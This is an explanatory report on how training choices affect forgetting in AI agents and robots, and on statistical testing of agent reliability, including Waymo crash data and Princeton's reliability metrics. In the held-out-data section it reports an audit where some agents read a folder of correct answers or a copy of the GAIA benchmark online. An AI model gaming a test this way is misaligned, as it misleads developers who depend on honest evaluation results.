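The source of the training examples also affects forgetting. In supervised fine-tuning, a model copies recorded solutions, often from people or other models, while in on-policy reinforcement learning it learns from its own recent attempts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on the same new tasks.

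Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering abilities such as general knowledge, following instructions and programming. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can in a simulator and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. Since training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between the two.

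Scores on old tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved with reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss elsewhere.

The proposed explanation is that a task often has many good solutions, and a model that learns from its own attempts tends towards those close to its starting policy. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 50% of attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the other 40%. If it learns to repeat its correct attempts in their existing proportions, it will use A 83% of the time and B 17%. The KL divergence from the original model is then log(1/0.6), or 0.51. If it instead learns to copy recorded solutions that all use B, it also succeeds every time, but the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying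 conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning reaches the successful policy with the smallest divergence.

They used a small network that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing to test whether divergence predicts forgetting. They fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones, so any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. A curve based on the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how much its parameters had changed explained at most 58%. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

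Two further results suggest that reinforcement learning isn't essential for limiting forgetting. The researchers calculated the set of digit labels with the smallest possible divergence, and a network given supervised training on those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the answers of a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning.

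According to Shenfeld and colleagues, a study by Lai and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but attributed this to reinforcement learning's use of wrong answers as negative examples. To compare the explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues tried four training methods on the chemistry questions. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like full reinforcement learning, while one that learned from right and wrong answers written by others behaved like supervised fine-tuning. These results favour Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, but they come from one task, and the methods also differed in other ways.

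KL divergence is useful to developers because they can measure it on the new task without any old data. If two versions of an agent are equally reliable at the place of use, the one with the smaller divergence will probably have forgotten less. When only supervised training is practical, the developer can favour example solutions that the model might have produced itself.

### Forgetting in multi-step agents

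Reinforcement learning can still seriously damage an agent's skills. Agents lost shopping skills in the 2026 studies by Liu and colleagues and by Xi and colleagues, even though Liu and colleagues had included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

These results don't contradict the comparison in *RL's Razor*, because supervised training on the same tasks might have caused larger losses. But they are a reason not to rely on reinforcement learning to prevent forgetting. Most of the old abilities that Shenfeld and colleagues tested in language models involve answering a single question. A model might keep those abilities while losing the habits it needs for a long series of actions.

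Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on the new task harms old skills, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models. They also didn't test off-policy methods, which learn partly from attempts by earlier policies or by people. Such methods are common in robotics, where every attempt takes time on a real machine.

### Narrow specialists on real robots

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, show how reliable a narrow policy can become with little data. Their system, HIL-SERL, trains directly on the real robot:

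1. An operator controls the robot for about five minutes to collect images of success and failure. A classifier learns from these and then provides the reward.
2. The operator usually demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over briefly when it gets stuck. These corrections become rarer as the robot improves.
4. Each training update draws half its data from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from a store of the robot's practice.

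The table compares HIL-SERL with imitation learning on some of the tasks, with 100 test trials for each result.

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card into a computer | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up a USB plug and insert it | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
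| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

The robots also worked faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation. For most tasks, the imitation policies had the same number of practice episodes and a similar amount of human correction. A perfect score in 100 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, but the advantage over imitation is clear.

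Luo and colleagues think practice helps because the robot learns to get back on course from many positions around the demonstrated path. Corrections also mattered for the precise tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, though the robot still flipped the object every time.

Each policy learned one task from scratch, apart from a pretrained image-processing component. The robots coped with some surprises, such as a moving circuit board or a person forcing the gripper open, but Luo and colleagues note that they didn't vary conditions extensively or test the robots in unstructured environments. Their training algorithm is off-policy, so *RL's Razor* doesn't cover it.

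The method in *ReF-HIL* (2026) also starts with 20 demonstrations and adds human corrections during practice, on five real tasks that include precision assembly and handling soft objects. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises earlier systems of this type, including HIL-SERL, for not explicitly addressing visual robustness. A policy that is perfect on one workbench could therefore perform worse under different lighting, and a developer should test for this before moving it.

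### Broad training for unfamiliar homes

A household robot needs much more variety. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning, so it is evidence only about the broad training stage.

The training data included about 400 hours from mobile robots in various real homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks and captioned images from the web. The second phase concentrated on household work with mobile robots. Black and colleagues argue that collecting robot data in enough homes to cover every plausible situation isn't feasible for a task as long as cleaning a kitchen.

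The trained robot could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. Black and colleagues credit the other sources of data for much of this ability. Data that look nothing like the place of use can therefore help a robot generalise, which is useful when each new home is expensive to visit.

### Practice on top of broad training

Amin and colleagues, from the same company, Physical Intelligence, added reinforcement learning to make a later model more reliable. Its broad stage used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots. The developers then made a specialist for each task:

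1. They fine-tune the broad model on demonstrations of the task.
2. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with an expert who corrects mistakes, and people record whether each attempt succeeded.
3. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The training program uses its predictions to label each action as better or worse than a set threshold.
4. The policy trains on all the data for the task, with these labels as an extra input. In use, it always receives the label for better actions.
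5. The developers repeat the process from step 2. Each time, they retrain from the original broad model instead of the latest specialist.

Restarting in this way also counters forgetting. Amin and colleagues found that it helped avoid drift over several rounds, although each round must reprocess all the earlier data for the task.

The table gives the practice data and results for three tasks, each after two rounds.

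| Task | Practice in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts | Over 90% success, 50% more items per hour |
| Assemble and label boxes | 600 attempts alone, 360 with corrections | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, twice as many boxes per hour |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar up | 600 attempts | 97% success |

The box robot got slower after the first round of practice and improved only after the second, so stopping after one round would have given the wrong impression of whether practice helped. Practice also took a lot of robot time. One round of box assembly would need 160 hours if every attempt took the full ten minutes allowed.

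On two harder tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with fine-tuning the same model on demonstrations alone. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

The laundry result suggests that a specialist can still work in a new place, but it doesn't show what happened to the model's other skills. The evaluation covered only laundry, coffee and boxes, and the broad model could do many more tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues did test a different skill after specialisation, but only with drawers in a simulator. A fuller test would run the broad model and each specialist on the same set of other tasks. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents the company's next model as a steerable generalist.

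### Choosing an approach

The choice depends mainly on how much the developer knows about where the agent will work.

| Situation | Training | Data to collect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known and stable place, such as one factory workstation | A specialist, preferably fine-tuned from a broad model, that can stop or ask for help | Records from the place, plus extra practice on rare conditions | The place changes and nobody notices |
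| A known family of places, such as 20 shops in a chain | Broad training across the family, then a fine-tuned copy for each site if the sites differ enough | A sample from each site and a list of how the sites vary | Too little data from each site |
| Unknown places, such as any home | Broad training, then practice on site if possible | As many different places as possible, with some held out for testing | Conditions that nobody thought to include |

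If an agent will be used only at a single workstation, it may not matter that it forgets other tasks. When the place of use is unknown, worst-case performance or regret may be a better objective than average reward. Between these two cases, it is hardest to decide how to divide the training budget between broad training and training for the place of use.

### Dividing 100,000 episodes

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. A chain has 20 shops and a budget of 100,000 training episodes for its customer-service agent, with testing paid for separately. It could start with this plan:

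| Purpose | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Pilot runs | 10,000 |
| Broad training: 300 conditions, 200 episodes each | 60,000 |
| Fine-tuning: 20 shops, 1,500 episodes each | 30,000 |

In each shop, 300 of the 1,500 fine-tuning episodes replay scenarios from the broad stage and 1,200 follow the shop's own mix of requests. A condition that makes up 1% of requests appears about 12 times in those 1,200 episodes, and one that makes up 0.1% appears about once. For rare requests, the agent has to rely on the 200 episodes from the broad stage.

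The pilot could train three agents for 2,500 episodes each, one on 25 conditions, one on 50 and one on 100, and test them in shops whose data they haven't used. It could then fine-tune the best agent in two shops for 1,200 episodes each, with tests after 600 and 1,200. Training and fine-tuning would use 9,900 episodes in total.

Suppose the results suggest that another 12,000 episodes of fine-tuning, or 600 per shop, would raise success in the existing shops by 1.5 percentage points. Spending the same 12,000 on broad training would raise it by only 0.5 points there, but by 4 points in any new shop that has no data of its own. If the chain plans to open k new shops of similar size, the total gains are

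fine-tuning: 20 × 1.5 = 30,
broad training: 20 × 0.5 + 4k = 10 + 4k.

The two are equal when k is 5. With fewer new shops, the chain should move episodes from broad training to fine-tuning, and with more it should do the opposite. The pilot runs are much smaller than the final ones, so they would give only rough estimates of these gains. At success rates around 95%, distinguishing even a 1.5-point difference from noise takes about 1,800 test episodes per agent.

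Two other pilot measurements could change the plan. The chain should test the two fine-tuned agents on the broad scenarios again. If they perform almost as well as before, it can drop the replay and give each shop 25% more episodes of its own. If they perform much worse, and the shops do receive unusual requests, it should replay more of the broad scenarios.

The chain should also test each of the two agents in the other's shop. If both do equally well in either shop, one shared policy may be enough for the whole chain. That policy could learn from all 24,000 representative episodes, in which a condition that occurs in 0.1% of episodes would appear about 24 times. But if late parcels are usually lost at one shop and usually just delayed at another, the shared policy would need an input that identifies the shop.

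## Testing for reliability and generalisation, and diagnosing failures

A developer needs to test a finished agent for both reliability and generalisation, because it can do well on one test and badly on the other. The reliability test uses scenarios sampled from the deployment distribution, and the generalisation test uses environments held out from training.

### Why one test is not enough

Testing an agent only where it will be used can hide a severe weakness elsewhere, as with the household agent that Liu and colleagues trained without written reasoning. A high average across other environments can also hide poor performance where the agent will be used. For example, an agent might average 95% across 20 held-out shops but do badly in the shop that bought it, because late parcels are common there and the agent handles them poorly.

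The two tests also need different samples. For reliability, the developer can set aside a random sample of recent requests before choosing any training data, but for generalisation, the developer has to set aside whole environments. If a chain of shops holds back a tenth of the conversations from every shop, the agent will still have trained in every shop, so the test will measure only how it handles new conversations in those shops. Holding back all the conversations from three shops tests how it handles a new shop.

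The number of held-out environments then matters more than the number of tasks in each. If success rates vary between shops with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average success rate over five shops has a standard error of about 4.5 points, even with thousands of requests per shop.

Held-out data can also leak. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes an audit of agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require web browsing. Some agents had access to a folder that held the correct answers, and others went to a website with a copy of the benchmark. The researchers have since blocked access to both.

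Developers can make a test unreliable by using it too often to choose between versions of an agent. If they compare 20 equally good versions, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Testing the chosen version once on a second held-out set avoids this bias.

### Counting failure-free runs

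Suppose an agent fails with probability p on a request drawn from the deployment distribution. The chance that n independent requests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To support a failure rate below p at 95% confidence, a test without failures needs enough runs to make this chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.001, n is 2,995. About 3,000 failure-free runs therefore support a success rate of at least 99.9%. When p is small, n is close to 3/p, so each additional nine in the success rate requires ten times as many runs.

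The developer can plan for a few failures by running a longer test:

| Failures allowed | Runs to support 99% | Runs to support 99.9% | Runs to support 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

A good agent is more likely to pass the longer test. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 requests has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 runs, but less than a 3% chance of more than two in 6,300. The developer has to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. Starting with 3,000 runs and extending the test to 4,700 after a single failure raises the chance of passing an agent that fails 0.1% of the time from 5% to 7.7%.

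The bound applies only to the distribution that the developer sampled. It also assumes independent requests, so repeated runs of the same task don't count as additional requests. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because an earlier study had found errors in them, and ran each task five times. An agent that passed all 130 runs could still fail on nearly 11% of similar tasks, because the test contains only 26 different ones.

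The agent must also stay the same throughout the test. If the developer repairs it after a failure, the count restarts at zero, because the repair may have broken something else. Repeating the test also gives an agent that isn't reliable enough more chances to pass by luck. If ten successive versions each fail 0.1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes a 3,000-run test.

### How far a self-driving car must drive

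*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, made this arithmetic well known. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it is no worse than they were, a self-driving car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. Estimating the car's own death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which would mean driving 8.8 billion miles if the car matched the human rate.

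Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating the reliability of autonomous vehicles could require hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would take existing fleets decades or centuries. According to GlobalSpec, Paddock said at the time that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

Demonstrating reliability for less serious events takes far less driving because they are more common. In a mailing-list post, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) read the RAND graph as showing that about a million miles would be enough for crashes of any kind. A hundred cars could drive that in a year at 10,000 miles each.

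Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It still doesn't compare fatal crashes separately, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. At the 2016 human rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, with a 5.2% chance of none, so even having no deaths would fall just short of showing a lower death rate with 95% confidence.

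The evidence is already strong for crashes with a serious injury or a death. Waymo reports 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. Allowing for chance in the smaller number, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, where its cars drove 8.6 million miles without such a crash. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

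Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, so its crash rates cover a series of agents. One bad release could go unnoticed in the combined rates, although the company says it evaluates each release separately before using it. The cars can also request information from a remote human in unusual situations, so the crash rates measure driving with that help available.

The figures also do not cover other driving conditions, because they come from surface streets in five urban areas with little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have noted that the cars are restricted to pre-mapped urban roads. The company made the comparison itself, but the crash data are public and peer-reviewed journals have published the methods.

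### Accelerated testing

A developer who can't drive billions of miles can make dangerous situations more common in the test and correct for this afterwards. The correction uses the same importance weights as in training:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ w(θ) · f, summed over N test runs.

Here f is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, and w(θ) is the scenario's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test.

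Suppose a car meets a certain dangerous situation on one trip in 10,000, crashes in 1% of those cases and never crashes otherwise. Its crash rate is then one per million trips. Ordinary testing would take 100 million trips to record 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. If every test trip includes the situation, 10,000 trips are enough. Weighting each crash by 0.0001, the situation's normal frequency, keeps the estimate at one per million.

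Unlike in training, such low weights do no harm here, since the agent isn't learning.

Feng, Sun and colleagues applied this principle to an automated vehicle in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the simulated cars around it to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, using only data from critical moments, an idea that Liu and Feng also defend in their paper on the curse of rarity. The researchers drove a real car on test tracks among these simulated cars and report that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic.

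As in training, the weights are only as accurate as the frequencies they are based on, and they can't correct for situations missing from the test. The estimate's margin of error doesn't reflect either problem, so a developer should compare the estimate with records from ordinary use, starting with near misses and minor crashes, which happen often enough to measure their rates.

An adversary that only looks for crashes, like the one Wei and colleagues used in training, can reveal weaknesses quickly, but the number of crashes it causes doesn't give a crash rate.

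### Twelve measures of reliability

A success rate doesn't tell the owner whether an agent will give the same answer tomorrow, or how much damage it will do when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues measure these qualities with twelve metrics in four groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | What the metrics measure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar cost | Run each task five times |
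| Robustness (3) | Accuracy kept when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded | Cause faults in 20% of calls, reformat data, write five paraphrases of each task |
| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), separates successes from failures (discrimination), or does both (Brier score) | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task |
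| Safety (2) | How often the agent keeps to the rules, and how serious its violations are | Have a language model review the transcripts |

The overall score is the average of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent behaves safely on 99% of tasks and does the greatest possible harm on the other 1%. Its safety score would be 0.99, so if safety were a fourth equal part of the average, the agent's overall score would be only 0.0025 lower than if it were perfectly safe. They therefore treat safety as a separate requirement that an agent must meet whatever its other scores.

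Fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were tested on GAIA and τ-bench. Across both benchmarks, the Princeton tracker lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate model scored 0.85 for reliability, slightly below the top score of 0.87, which went to a model with 74.6% accuracy.

Comparing two models on the τ-bench airline tasks shows where the gains came from. The figures are from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2* pages.

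| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 36% | 95% |

Accuracy almost tripled, but consistency hardly changed. The older model's higher robustness doesn't mean much, because robustness is the share of an agent's original accuracy that it keeps, and a model that solves only about five of 26 tasks has little accuracy to lose.

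Most of the improvement was in predictability, but GPT-5.2 was still poor at distinguishing its successes from its failures. Its discrimination score was 0.57, where guessing would give 0.50. This means that, given a random success and a random failure, the model would have been more confident about the success only 57% of the time. Its stated confidence would therefore be a poor signal for when to call a member of staff.

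### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

The comparison between accuracy and reliability depends partly on their scales. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so weak models can start with a high reliability score. Another way to compare the two is by how much of the shortfall from a perfect score disappears. Between the least and most accurate models, the failure rate fell by 76%, from 83.3% to 20%, while the shortfall in reliability fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. Reliability still improved less, but the difference is smaller than the raw ranges suggest.

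Rabanser and colleagues answer two other objections. The first is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, which they accept only when accuracy is close to perfect. The second is that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool, for example, should produce different ideas each time. They reply that developers can leave out or reweight any metric that doesn't suit the agent's purpose.

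In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes work once accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%. They think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before, so they don't expect perfect reliability in about three years, though they acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach it by then.

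The newer models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors, but the Princeton tracker reports no improvement in their reliability on GAIA. Reliability scores also depend on the tasks tested. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a reliability of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other, and most of the gap is in consistency. The tracker doesn't yet cover later models, but Li and colleagues found in their 20-run tests that Claude Opus 5 was still inconsistent on many business tasks.

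The study is also limited because it used one set of supporting software for each benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety. Where the settings allowed, the researchers set the models to produce their most probable output at every step, so agents in ordinary use may vary more. The evidence that reliability needs separate measurement is strong, but the exact scores may not apply to other agents or tasks.

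### New scenarios or repeated runs

Measuring consistency takes repeated runs of the same scenario, which leaves less money for new scenarios. For the mean success rate, a formula gives the best balance. Suppose a developer tests M scenarios with K runs each. If creating a scenario costs C_s and each run costs C_r, the budget is

B = M · (C_s + K · C_r).

Let V_b be the variance in success rates between scenarios, and V_w the average variance between runs of the same scenario. The variance of the estimated mean is then

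(V_b + V_w/K) / M.

More scenarios reduce both parts of this error, while more runs reduce only the second. For a fixed budget, the error is smallest when

K = √[(C_s / C_r) · (V_w / V_b)].

If a scenario costs 100 times as much as a run and the variance within scenarios is 4 times the variance between them, K is √(100 × 4), or 20. The table applies this to a $6,000 budget, where each scenario costs $10, each run costs 10 cents and the success rate is 80%.

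| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 594 | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 500 | 0.9 points |
| 200 | 200 | 1.3 points |

A pilot test can provide estimates of the two variances. For GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks, we can calculate them from the published scores. Its outcome consistency of 0.795 implies a variance within tasks of about 0.064, after a correction for having only five runs. The total variance for a 60.3% success rate is 0.603 × 0.397 = 0.239, which leaves 0.175 between tasks. The ratio of within-task to between-task variance is therefore 0.37, so even if a new scenario costs 100 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per scenario is about 6. If scenarios can be taken from existing records at almost no cost, one run of each is enough.

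The formula is for estimating mean success, not finding rare failures. If an agent always fails in 1% of scenarios, repeating the other 99% won't reveal the problem, so the developer should test as many scenarios as possible. If the agent instead fails once in 1,000 runs of every scenario, the total number of runs matters more than the number of scenarios. Estimating pass^k directly requires at least k runs of each scenario.

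### From signs to causes

Once a test has found failures, the developer should sort them by condition before changing the training data. In Waymo's figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below it. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The counts include crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo car, so more training may not prevent all of them.

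The table lists five common patterns.

| Sign | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good on training scenarios, poor on new ones of the same kind | Too few different scenarios, so the agent has memorised them | Train on half as many scenarios and see whether the gap grows | Add new scenarios rather than more episodes on old ones |
| Good on both, poor in use | Wrong mix of conditions, missing conditions or an inaccurate simulator | Recalculate the test score with the frequencies found in use | Correct the mix, add the missing conditions or improve the simulator |
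| Cautious everywhere | Hidden dangers too common in training, too wide a range of settings or too large a penalty | Compare the frequency of each danger in training and in use | Restore the real frequencies, narrow the range, correct the reward, or add a sensor or memory |
| Different results on identical runs | Random choice of actions, or a skill the agent has only partly learned | Repeat the runs with less randomness in the agent's choices | Reduce that randomness, or train more on tasks with mixed results |
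| Worse on old tasks after fine-tuning | Forgetting | Compare the agent with its earlier version on the same old tasks | Replay old scenarios, penalise distance from the earlier policy, or keep separate copies |

When an agent does well in tests but poorly in use, recalculating its test score for the real mix of requests often helps narrow down the cause. Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of ordinary requests and 60% of difficult ones. If difficult requests make up 10% of the test, it scores 91.5%. If they make up 30% of real requests, its expected success rate is 84.5%. A measured rate of about 84% would suggest that the difference in mix explains the drop. A rate of 70% would mean that something else is wrong, such as a simulated customer who is more patient than the real ones.

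Different causes can also produce the same symptom. An agent may drive slowly because its training contained too much ice, or because it never learned to recover from a skid, which makes slow driving its best choice. The developer can test for this by making it drive fast on dry and icy roads. If it copes well, it expects ice too often, and if it crashes, it needs more practice.

Rabanser and colleagues found that models gave inconsistent results even with random word choice switched off, possibly because of factors such as rounding errors and changes in server load. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Replacing an inconsistent agent with a more capable one may therefore not fix the problem.

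### Watching for changes in use

A test result can go out of date even if the agent doesn't change. For example, a supplier may change a date format, or a shop may start selling presents and receive many more gift returns. Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning tests regularly. Between tests, a developer can monitor the mix of requests, the success rate for each type of request and how often the agent asks for help.

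If the developer has a success rate for each condition, they can recalculate the overall rate when the frequencies of those conditions change, without running a new test. A new tool, a new kind of request or a change to the model requires a new test, because the old results came from a different agent or a different set of tasks.

Monitoring reveals a problem sooner when the problem affects more requests. For example, a shop that receives 100,000 requests a year gets about 1,920 a week. If 1% normally fail, that is about 19 failures a week. An alarm set at 33 failures a week would go off by chance only about once in seven years. If the failure rate doubled, the alarm would have an 83% chance of going off in the first week.

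The same alarm would miss a complete breakdown in gift returns. The shop receives only about two a week, so the total would rise from 19 failures to 21. A separate count for gift returns would reveal the breakdown in less than three weeks, after five failures in a row. If the agent normally fails on 10% of gift returns, that would happen by chance only once in 100,000 sets of five.

Monitoring also requires finding out which attempts failed. Customers are much more likely to complain about a missing refund than about one that was too large. The shop should therefore have staff check a random sample of all conversations, including those that appeared to go well.
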